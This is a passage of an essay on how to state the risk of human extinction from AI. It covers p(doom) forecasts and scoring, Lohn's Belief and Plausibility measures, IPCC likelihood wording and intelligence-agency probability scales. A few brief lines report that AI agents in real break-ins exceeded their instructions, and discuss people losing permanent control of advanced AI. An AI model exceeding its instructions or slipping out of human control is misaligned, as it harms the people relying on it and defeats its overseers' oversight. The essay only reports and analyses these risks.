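2. On those questions, F's average advantage is roughly 0.01 under the logarithmic score and 0.01², or 0.0001, under the Brier score.
3. Spread over all the questions, the advantage shrinks by another factor of a hundred, to 0.0001 and 0.000001.
4. Luck matters far more. The scores have a variance of about 0.1, so after N forecasts the average is still uncertain by about √(0.1/N).

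For F's advantage to stand out, it should be around three times that uncertainty, which means that N has to be about 9 × 0.1 divided by the square of the advantage:

Logarithmic score: 0.9 / 0.0001² = 90 million

Brier score: 0.9 / 0.000001² = 900 billion

Narayanan and Kapoor put these sizes at roughly a hundred million and a trillion. They conclude that nobody could ever detect a forecaster who overestimates rare risks.

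That conclusion is too strong, because F and G answer different questions in this example and each has their own luck. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only where their forecasts did, and most of the luck would cancel out. By a similar calculation, about 100,000 questions would then be enough under either rule. G would have said 1% on about 1,000 of them and so would expect ten of those events to happen, but on average only five would.

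Nobody has 1,000 settled questions that resemble AI extinction to test forecasters on. If someone with an excellent record on elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it, because skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. This lack of comparable cases is a bigger obstacle than the statistics.

Defenders of forecasting suggest checking how well people predict shorter-term developments in AI, and giving less weight to those who are repeatedly surprised by its progress. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful if the milestones are meaningful. In 2024, more than 1,300 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that figure only because the question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics,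 physics and computer science. They thought policymakers could learn very little from such performance.

Short-term questions may not settle much about extinction. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the institute's search for questions that would bring worried and sceptical forecasters closer together by 2030. The two groups were about 25 percentage points apart, and the best question was expected to close the gap by only one point.

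### Whether the estimates run too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and forecasting attracts people who already worry about existential risk. Some people in AI safety also state a high p(doom) to show their commitment. If a group of forecasters always favoured the party in power, a few election results would reveal the bias, but forecasters will get no such results to correct a shared bias about extinction.

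Scoring may also push forecasters toward higher numbers. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, but the expected penalty for saying 1% when the true probability is one in a million is tiny. A forecaster who can't decide between 0% and 1% is therefore safer saying 1%.

titotal adds that people can overestimate a risk by trying to be humble. Asked whether the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption in the next 50 years, someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might say 5%, because 1% sounds overconfident. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so the humble answer is 700 times too high. The form of the question matters too, as the public's much lower answers in odds showed (the median was one in 15 million for extinction from any cause, and one in 30 million for extinction caused by AI).

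Estimates could also be too low, because people tend to assume that the future will resemble the past, and some avoid information that would frighten them. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor say they find such reasons less persuasive and leave them aside because people who want to restrict others' freedom should carry the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for a political debate, but judging how large the risk is requires considering errors in both directions.

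A track record can also make people who ignore rare dangers look like better forecasters than they are. Suppose a worldwide catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. The chance of getting through 30 years without it is 0.98^30, or about 55%. If that happens, someone who said 0% every year will score better than someone who correctly said 2%. All this is a reason to widen the range of estimates, but it doesn't show whether they should be higher or lower.

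### Who has to justify a policy

Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state in a democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would take something useful away from many people and companies because of a danger that might not exist. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

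A reader of the essay replied that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If the risk can't be estimated, nobody can be confident that it is low. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. This is a forecast about the same unprecedented event, even without a number, so the objections to other people's forecasts apply to it too. The reader also suggested that policies should do some good if the risk is *high*, which seems a reasonable addition.

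Refusing to give a number doesn't remove it from the decision. Karger points out that people at congressional hearings on AI often assume that the risk is large enough to matter, but rarely give the probability they are starting from. The hidden figure is sometimes easy to work out. A policy is worth its cost if the risk is above

break-even probability = cost / (share of the risk it removes × loss if the catastrophe happens)

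Suppose a $10 billion programme would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people by a tenth, and a government values each life at $1 million. The loss would be $800 trillion, so the programme breaks even if the probability of the catastrophe is 10 billion / (0.1 × 800 trillion) = 0.0125%, or one in 8,000. A government that turns the programme down as poor value is acting as if the risk were lower than that, or as if the programme wouldn't work.

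The dispute over p(doom) hardly matters for a programme this cheap. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction alone is 30 times the break-even figure. A long halt to AI development would cost far more, and its break-even probability could easily lie between the sceptics' estimates and those of worried experts. The policy decision would then depend on which estimate was used, so Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a justification is strongest when a number would be most useful. Any estimate of how much of the risk a policy removes also needs justifying, since nobody has measured that either.

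### What people hear in a number

Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, gave her p(doom) as about 15% on the podcast Hard Fork in November 2023 (The New York Times, *Personalized GPTs Are Here*, 2023). She presented this as an optimistic view. Narayanan and Kapoor report that experts were bewildered, and say they would reserve "optimist" for a figure about a thousand times lower. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, three-quarters of the AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 12% or less.

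Narayanan and Kapoor think this shows that the numbers don't communicate anything. Experts turn a vague fear into a percentage, which policymakers then turn back into a vague feeling. But people noticed the problem only because Khan gave a number. If she had just called herself an optimist, no expert would have been bewildered, and nobody would have learned that she still saw about a one in seven chance of disaster.

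Forecasts in words are also harder to score. On 28 January 2022, President Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine a "distinct possibility". On Metaculus, the combined forecast that Russia would invade before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% on the day Biden spoke and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Anyone can score the Metaculus forecasts and see when they changed, but nobody can say how wrong Biden would have been if Russia had not invaded. Rounding good forecasts into a few broad phrases also makes them less accurate. Ukraine was a much easier case than AI extinction, though, because the deadline was less than a year away and forecasters had plenty of earlier wars to learn from.

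Karger accepts part of the criticism. He says forecasters don't yet know how to get reliable answers from people about very unlikely events, and that policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" without an explanation. He still thinks published figures give people a common starting point for saying how much more or less worried they are, and why.

His institute's work with the worried and sceptical groups supports him on this. The worried group gave an 88% chance of very powerful AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 90%. Over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance of a set of very bad outcomes from AI, and the sceptics gave 30%. Those outcomes included more than extinction, so the figures aren't comparable with the groups' risk estimates for 2100. But they suggest that the sceptics mostly disagree about when the danger will come, which would have been hard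 to learn from words such as "worried" and "sceptical".

### Preparing for AI without relying on a forecast

Two years after the essay, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offered a more developed alternative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They announced a research organisation called STABL and set out four theses, none of which is a probability. They consider advanced AI transformative, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast it transforms society. They think institutions keep society stable but need serious reform. They also want many kinds of defence against AI risks, with much more attention to resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm.

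They place this view on a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential against how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable model and its effects on the world. They say many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's harshest critics, who see slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe. Others take the obstacles seriously but treat existing institutions as fixed. The missing quadrant is for people who take both the potential and the obstacles seriously.

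Instead of forecasting self-improving AI, Kapoor and colleagues plan to test regularly whether AI agents can carry out open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Such tests can give early warning, and anyone can repeat them on the next model, which isn't possible with a p(doom) estimate.

The approach works well for measures that are worth taking at almost any level of risk, such as better hospitals and backup power. But somebody still has to judge how much to spend on resilience and which test result would justify more drastic action, and both decisions depend on how likely a disaster seems. The statement that capabilities will "continue improving quickly" is also a forecast, even though it doesn't include a number.

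### Belief and Plausibility

Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, would keep the numbers but ask for more of them. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, starts with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and you know nothing about the other three. There are three sensible answers to questions about rolling a star:

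- You can be sure of only one star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, or 17%. Lohn calls this Belief.
- One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so you might estimate the probability at 1/3, or 33%.
- Only two sides are definitely blank, so up to four could have stars. Plausibility, which is whatever the evidence against a star hasn't ruled out, is 4/6, or 67%.

Belief and Plausibility are 50 percentage points apart because you haven't seen half the die. If you looked at every side, all three answers would be the same number.

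The same method works for a catastrophe. Let C be the strength of the evidence that it will happen, N the strength of the evidence that it won't, and I the ignorance that remains, so that the three add up to 1. Then

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

Probability = C / (C + N)

For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6, and the formulas give the answers above.

Lohn then applies them to the 25% that the worried group gave for an existential catastrophe by 2100 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The institute asked only for a probability, so nobody knows which of these an expert had in mind:

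| What an expert who says 25% might mean | Evidence for (C) | Evidence against (N) | Ignorance (I) | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I have strong evidence on both sides, and it favours survival by three to one | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| I have almost no evidence, but what there is favours survival by three to one | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| I have some evidence of catastrophe and none against it | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 25% | 100% |

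Lohn's formula gives a probability of 25% for both of the first two experts. The third uses "probability" to mean what Lohn calls Belief.

A lawmaker should treat the first two experts differently. The first has all the available evidence, so more research won't change the 25%, and the government has to decide whether to accept that risk. The second expert's figure could change completely after one good study, so funding that study is an obvious first step, although waiting for its results may be dangerous.

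The second expert's 25% also depends on an assumption in Lohn's formula, that what we don't know will turn out like what we do know. If you instead gave each unseen side of the die an even chance of having a star, the probability of rolling a star would be 5/12, or 42%, instead of 33%. Splitting the second expert's ignorance evenly in the same way would raise the probability of catastrophe from 25% to almost 50%, because when someone knows next to nothing, the method of calculation can affect the result more than the evidence does.

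Combining several experts' answers makes this worse. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe, another is 20% certain, and their evidence is independent. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If they represent evidence against catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4%. Lohn acknowledges that different rules can produce strange and conflicting results, and that experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable. Experts have also had less practice with Belief than with probability, so their answers may be less accurate. Lohn recommends the method mainly because it makes people's reasoning clearer.

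Lohn's approach would require little extra from lawmakers. They would still request a probability, then ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Those questions would have been useful at the New York City Council in October, when OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer answered a request to quantify the risk with "I don't know". In Lohn's terms, Dwyer was reporting a high level of ignorance, and a councillor could then have asked what evidence the company had on each side.

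Lawmakers would also have to remember that the answers needn't add up to 100%, and that a high Plausibility can simply mean that nobody knows. Lohn expects some alarmingly large Plausibility figures and thinks they might lead to stronger policies. They might also lead to the headline "AI extinction 99.7% plausible, expert says", which would make an admission of ignorance sound like a prediction. Anyone who publishes a Plausibility figure should put the Belief figure in the same sentence.

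### Warnings without a number

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 professors of AI signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement names an event and compares it with two other dangers but gives no probability, deadline or policy.

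A person who puts the risk at 1% and another who puts it at 90% could both sign that statement, so it would be wrong to report that the signatories think extinction is likely, or to use a signature as evidence of anyone's p(doom). But the sentence is short enough to quote in full, and it has no qualifiers that a reporter might drop. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with it but call it "admirably blunt". The statement still implies roughly a minimum probability, since few people would rank AI with nuclear war if they thought the chance of extinction was one in a billion.

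Other warnings make a claim about likelihood without giving a number. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says AI companies are building technology that is "likely to cause human extinction". It also calls extinction "the expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and says smarter-than-human AI this decade "will" bring an unprecedented catastrophe. These phrases are as vague as the "most likely outcome" in the institute's 2023 statement to the Senate. *The Problem* supports its case with two of Hinton's figures, 10% and more than 50%, but 10% is much lower than most people's idea of "likely". Sceptics who call the risk "negligible" are no clearer, because that could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion.

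### When each choice is defensible

Forecasters can reasonably publish a number if they can name the event and the deadline, explain their reasons, and give roughly the same answer in odds as in percentages. Someone who says 5% when asked for a percentage and one in a million when asked for odds doesn't have an estimate yet and should say so. Forecasters should present the number as one person's judgement. It can help justify a cheap precaution, where only the rough size of the risk matters. A government that wants to ban something also needs to show the public the reasoning and evidence, because people who disagree can't assess the case from the number alone.

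Belief and Plausibility suit written testimony or a long hearing, where an expert has room to explain what is known and what isn't. They are a poor choice for a social media post, because people who repeat it will soon drop one of the two figures.

Words alone work well when the claim is about priorities, or when people who assign very different probabilities agree on what to do. They are also better than a made-up figure when the evidence is too weak to support one, which is why the IPCC sets conditions for stating a likelihood. But "likely" and "negligible" describe probabilities, so a speaker who uses them should be willing to give a range.

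People can also fairly refuse to give any estimate if the question doesn't define the event, or if a policy would be worth adopting at every level of risk that informed people find credible. In other cases, a reporter can ask an official who won't give a probability what level of risk the department's budget is based on.

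## Stating likelihood and confidence by the IPCC's rules

Climate scientists also have to choose between numbers and words, and they have written rules for this. The IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, expects its authors to judge how good and how consistent the evidence is before they state a probability. If the evidence is too weak to support one, they say so instead. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the procedure in a few pages, and most of it would work for AI.

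### From evidence to a likelihood

A team of authors takes each main finding through these steps:

1. Each author writes down a view of the uncertainty before the group discusses it. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest this because groups tend to settle on one view and become overconfident in it.
2. The team rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Several independent lines of good evidence that point the same way usually count as robust.
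3. The team rates the agreement as low, medium or high.
4. Where possible, the team turns the two ratings into a level of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high.
5. If the evidence supports a probability, the team can state a likelihood, usually in place of the confidence level.
6. The team explains in the chapter how it reached its judgement, so that a reader can trace the finding back to the evidence.

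The grid shows what authors may report for each pair of ratings. "Ratings only" means they report only the pair itself, for example "limited evidence, low agreement".

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Confidence or likelihood if possible, otherwise ratings only | Confidence or likelihood if possible, otherwise ratings only | Confidence or likelihood |
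| Medium agreement | No specific rule | No specific rule | Confidence or likelihood if possible, otherwise ratings only |
| Low agreement | Ratings only | No specific rule | Confidence or likelihood if possible, otherwise ratings only |

Confidence rises towards the top right corner, but no square has a fixed level, so one careful team could give a finding "medium" confidence and another could give it "high". Confidence is not a probability, so "high confidence" doesn't mean 80%, and a team can have high confidence that something is very unlikely.

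For likelihood, the IPCC does tie each term to a range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99 to 100% |
| Extremely likely (optional) | 95 to 100% |
| Very likely | 90 to 100% |
| Likely | 66 to 100% |
| More likely than not (optional) | More than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33 to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0 to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0 to 10% |
| Extremely unlikely (optional) | 0 to 5% |
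| Exceptionally unlikely | 0 to 1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", and "unlikely" covers any chance from zero to one in three. Authors who know enough to give a narrower range, such as 90 to 95%, should preferably give that range instead of the words. They should not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

If authors know only that something will increase, or only its rough size, they give a level of confidence where they can. If they can give a range, they may be able to attach a likelihood to it. They should state the likelihood of a single event only if they have high or very high confidence. If nobody understands the process well, they should give only their ratings of evidence and agreement and an explanation, without a confidence level.

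Mastrandrea and colleagues let authors omit the confidence level beside a likelihood when confidence is high or very high. This leaves a loophole, because it suggests that authors could state a likelihood with low confidence as long as they said so.

Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both* that the IPCC had not updated the rules since 2010, although critics complained that the fifth assessment applied them inconsistently and that the differences between the scales were unclear. The sixth assessment, published between 2021 and 2023, kept them. Authors are now drafting the seventh, and it isn't clear whether they will use revised rules. In March 2026 the IPCC put off a review of its general principles and procedures, but the uncertainty guidance is a separate document, so the delay doesn't settle the question. Anyone who quotes "likely" from the seventh assessment should check the scale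 printed in it.

### Who checks the wording

Outside experts comment on the first draft of an IPCC report, and experts and governments comment on the second. For the physical-science volume of the seventh assessment, the IPCC (2026) scheduled the first round of comments for 10 August to 2 October 2026. Review editors, who oversee how authors respond to comments, also help keep the calibrated language consistent.

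Government delegates then approve each line of the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most journalists read. The authors attend the meeting and can object to a change that their chapters don't support. Delegates accept the much longer chapters without debating each sentence.

A government can't easily disown a finding after its delegates have agreed to the word "likely". But any government can hold out for a weaker sentence, and agreement takes time. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) describes a session that ended more than 30 hours late without a deal on the timetable for the seventh assessment. Thirteen months later, the governments still had not formally decided on a timetable. An AI panel working at this pace would describe models that companies had already replaced.

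### What readers think the words mean

The IPCC's definition of "likely" doesn't help readers who think the word means something else. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the intended probability. Some saw only the words, some could open the IPCC's table, and others saw a numerical range beside each term.

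A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely", officially more than 90%, to mean less than 70%. "Very unlikely" officially means less than 10%, but the median reading was 33% when the sentence contained no numbers and 17% when it did. Three sentences had double negatives, such as "very unlikely" that heat waves will "not continue to become more frequent". These probably didn't cause the misreadings, because answers didn't differ systematically between sentences that used the same term.

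Budescu and three colleagues published a much larger test in 2014, with 25 samples of people in 24 countries, 17 languages and almost 11,000 valid responses. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes the design. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports. One group, chosen at random, could consult the official table, while the other saw the range inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The results show how many best estimates fell within the official range:

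| Term | Official range | Table available | Numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 19% | 37% |

People in every sample read the terms as closer to 50% than the authors intended. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that people in Budescu's research read "very likely" as 62% on average and "very unlikely" as 41%. If people read statements about AI the same way, an expert who calls a catastrophe "very unlikely" to reassure them could leave them thinking the chance is about 40%.

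Printing the numbers raised the average share of estimates that fell within the correct range from 27% to 40%. The table helped so little partly because people opened it only one time in eight, according to Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) in *Verbal probabilities*. Some people who saw the range and still gave an estimate outside it may have been reporting their own opinion about the climate instead of what the authors meant.

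Wintle and colleagues ran a similar test on 924 people, using a US intelligence scale whose ranges don't overlap. The average match between each person's range and the official one was 32% with words alone and 66% with the numbers in brackets. A link to the table, or numbers that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, helped much less. Both experiments support putting the numbers in the sentence, but they measured different things, so the 66% doesn't prove that the intelligence scale is clearer.

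The IPCC could also change the ranges to fit what people already think the words mean. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, derived such ranges from Americans' answers and tested them on British and Australian answers. Between 40% and 50% of best estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with about 26% for the official ones. However, one version defined "likely" as 45 to 65%, so an event could have been called likely with less than a 50% chance of happening. Keeping the official ranges and printing them each time seems better.

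Two IPCC authors disagreed about the 2014 results when Verma, Howgego and Padma reported on them. Shreekant Gupta thought the IPCC should consider the study carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no reason for change, because policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and none had "raised any serious objection". But people who misread a word usually don't realise it, so they have no reason to object. EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, reviewed the research on such scales when it adapted the IPCC scale for its own scientists. According to its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, all of that research criticised using words alone.

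### How a 2018 report became "12 years"

Only the IPCC's own authors have to follow its rules. In October 2018 the IPCC published a special report, *Global Warming of 1.5°C*, whose summary mentioned 2030 in two findings. One was about when the world would reach 1.5°C of warming, and the other was about how fast emissions would have to fall to keep warming to about that level. The Guardian's headline was "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN". Three months later, US Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said young people felt that the world would end in 12 years "if we don't address climate change". She later said she hadn't meant it literally.

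| Version | Event | Date | Condition | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, on warming | Warming reaches 1.5°C | Between 2030 and 2052 | If warming continues at the current rate | "Likely", high confidence |
| IPCC, on emissions | Carbon dioxide emissions fall about 45% from 2010 levels | By 2030 | In modelled futures that stay at or close to 1.5°C | Middle half of the models: 40 to 60% |
| The Guardian's headline | Time runs out to limit a catastrophe | 12 years | None | None |
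| Ocasio-Cortez | The world ends | 12 years | If nobody addresses climate change | None |

The number 12 is 2030 minus 2018. But in the IPCC's summary, 2030 was the early end of a 22-year range in one finding and a milestone for emissions in the other, not the date of a catastrophe. Warming of 1.5°C does serious damage, and the IPCC expected more with every further fraction of a degree, but it didn't describe a point at which damage would suddenly jump.

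"12 years to act" also made the task sound easier than it was. Governments would have had to start almost at once to cut emissions by nearly half by 2030, but someone who hears that there are 12 years left may think the first few can be spent on planning. Myles Allen, who helped write the report, asked protesters in 2019 to stop saying that something globally bad would happen in 2030.

The IPCC gave the range, the condition, the likelihood and the confidence, but people repeating the finding left out all four because a year is much easier to remember. Similarly, within days, some reports turned Evan Hubinger's "within the next decade" into 2030. If an author must include a year, putting the condition in the same clause helps, because anyone who quotes the year then has to cut the condition deliberately.

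### Unlikely outcomes with very large effects

Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to include the worst outcomes even when the evidence is too weak to state a probability, because an improbable outcome can still matter a great deal if it is huge or irreversible. They ask authors to use numbers where possible and words where not.

The physical-science volume of the sixth assessment, published in 2021, shows how this works for sea level. It projects that with very high emissions, the sea would likely rise by 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. It adds that a rise approaching 2 metres "cannot be ruled out", with low confidence, because scientists don't understand well enough how ice sheets break up. Its graph shows this case as a separate dashed line outside the likely range, so a city planning a flood barrier could see the bad case without mistaking it for the forecast.

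The IPCC was more cautious in 2021 than in 2007 about the Atlantic Ocean's circulation, which carries heat north. The 2007 report called a large, abrupt change this century "very unlikely". The 2021 report stated only medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100. It gave no likelihood because the rules require a confidence level alone when the evidence won't support a likelihood.

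"Cannot be ruled out" doesn't tell readers how likely an outcome is, since it is equally true of a 10% chance and a one-in-a-million chance. The IPCC's label "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes" can also mislead. The IPCC's glossary says the label also covers outcomes whose probability is "not well known", but most readers would assume that somebody had judged the probability to be low. Using the label for AI would mean taking a side in the argument, because some of the best-known researchers think the probability is high.

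### Applying the rules to human extinction from AI

The claim that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, for example, rests on limited evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the evidence for risks from future AI capabilities comes from modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. This year's break-ins by AI agents add real events, but they show that agents will exceed their instructions, which falls far short of showing that AI will kill everyone.

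Agreement is low, since estimates differed enormously in both the 2023 survey of AI researchers and the 2022 forecasting tournament.

This puts the claim in the bottom left square of the grid, where authors may report only the two ratings, not a likelihood or even "low confidence".

The IPCC accepts surveys of experts as a basis for likelihood, but its authors should still have high confidence in the result. Although the tournament's organisers measured opinions carefully, their care doesn't make the reasons behind those opinions any stronger.

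If the rules did permit a term, Geoffrey Hinton's public figure of 10 to 20% would be "unlikely", and his own figure of more than 50% would be "more likely than not". The AI experts' 3% would be "extremely unlikely" and the superforecasters' 0.38% "exceptionally unlikely". A politician could then say that Hinton considers extinction unlikely and be correct by the IPCC's table. Yet few people would describe a plane with a 15% chance of crashing only as unlikely to crash. For an outcome as bad as extinction, a numerical range is much better than the word.

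The rules are more useful if an assessor splits the claim into parts. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to judge a cause separately from an effect that depends on it. These ratings are one reasonable attempt, and another assessor might move some of them by a square:

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | What authors could report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents sometimes break their instructions | Robust | High | A plain fact |
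| Nobody has a reliable method for controlling AI far more capable than people | Medium | High | High confidence |
| Companies will build such AI by 2100 | Medium | Medium | Medium confidence |
| People will lose control of it permanently | Limited | Low | Ratings only |
| Losing control will lead to extinction | Limited | Low | Ratings only |

A lawmaker would learn more from this table than from a single percentage, because it separates what researchers have observed from what they are arguing about. The weak evidence is all at the end of the chain, so new research would help most there.

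An assessment could then state the claim in two sentences: "Human extinction caused by AI before 2100 cannot be ruled out (limited evidence, low agreement). Published estimates range from well below 1% to more than 50%." The second sentence describes what people have said, so it doesn't commit the assessors to a probability. It also fixes the main weakness of "cannot be ruled out" by showing readers that many informed people put the risk far above one in a million.

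### How the two international AI reports word it

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired. Advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations gave technical feedback, but the writers had full discretion over the text. No government could insist on weaker wording, and the second edition came out about a year after the first. The drawback is that no government has formally agreed to any of the findings.

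Bengio and colleagues mostly use everyday words for likelihood. They present four scenarios for AI in 2030, from stalled progress to AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work, and call all four "plausible". A reader can't tell whether they think one is ten times as probable as another. They also write that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", without tying "likely" to a percentage.

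They do print numbers where forecasters have supplied them. The median forecast in one expert survey is that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. For loss of control, they write that the "likelihood, nature, and timing remain uncertain". An IPCC team would probably have withheld a likelihood for the same reason. But "uncertain" doesn't show whether the evidence is thin, the experts disagree, or both. Disagreement is at least part of the reason. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that the writers noted that experts' opinions vary greatly, with some calling loss of control implausible and others finding it "sufficiently likely".

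In 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a separate 40-member scientific panel on AI. The panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". "May" is compatible with any probability above zero. The members describe the text as a "broad consensus" and don't expect everyone to endorse every point. That is honest, but readers can't tell whether the doubts concern the catastrophic outcomes or something minor, even though the panel's mandate includes recording disagreements.

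Early press coverage changed this wording. The panel wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". The Kurdish news outlet Rudaw opened its story with a warning that nothing guarantees AI "will remain under human control". An agent can violate an instruction, for example by deleting the wrong file, and still be under human control. Rudaw's opening exaggerates, but it has some basis, because the panel says elsewhere that reliable methods for keeping control are lacking. Rudaw also quotes the panel's original sentence further down.

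The two reports are also less independent than they look. Bengio chaired one and co-chairs the panel behind the other, and at least two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the report he chaired. Citing both in a speech as separate confirmation would mean counting some of the same people twice.

The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. The panel could add ratings for evidence and agreement after each main finding without settling on a single probability. Readers would then know whether "may" reflects a lack of evidence or disagreement among the members.

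## Stating likelihood and confidence by intelligence agencies' rules

Intelligence analysts often have to state a likelihood in cases where the IPCC would let its authors decline to give one. The analysts' evidence is usually incomplete, a foreign government may have faked some of it, and a president or minister has to decide soon anyway. Most AI forecasters are in a similar position, so the agencies' rules may suit them better than the IPCC's.

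### One phrase, from 20% to 80%

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a senior State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the report, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

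Kent then asked the other board members, who had all approved the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers were scattered from about 20% to 80%, he writes in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). It was the board's 29th report, and Kent wondered whether its members had really agreed on any of the others.

Other people also disagreed about what the phrase meant. In a survey the CIA published, analysts most often took "serious possibility" to mean 60% and policy officers 70%, but only about half of each group came within 10 points of its most common answer.

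This kind of confusion can lead to bad decisions. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts how US military chiefs assessed a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Among themselves they put the chance of success at about 30%, but they told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable and approved the invasion, which failed.

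Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the vocabulary. They began with 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. They then started from the numbers and settled on five bands:

| Term | Centre | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87 to 99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63 to 87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40 to 60% |
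| Probably not | 30% | 20 to 40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2 to 12% |

They kept "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned adjectives in front of it, as in "serious possibility" or "distinct possibility". Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, thought the scheme gave language a false precision, and Kent gave up on getting everyone to adopt it.

Analysts could rarely say that an estimate was impossible to make, because officials would ask what they were being paid for. Kent's office once had to produce tables showing how a country might divide its nuclear material among weapons that didn't exist yet. In case somebody separated the tables from their warnings, the office printed a notice in red across the tables forbidding their use without the full warnings. Someone who posts a chart of AI forecasts today could likewise print the event and the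 deadline on the chart itself.

### The American and British scales

The United States and Britain now each have an official scale for stating likelihood. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets out the American scale in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Directive 203 and last revised in June 2023. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that sets standards for British analysts, sets out the British scale in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The British scale is called the Probability Yardstick.

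| US term | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1 to 5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5 to 20% | Highly unlikely | 10 to 20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20 to 45% | Unlikely | 25 to 35% |
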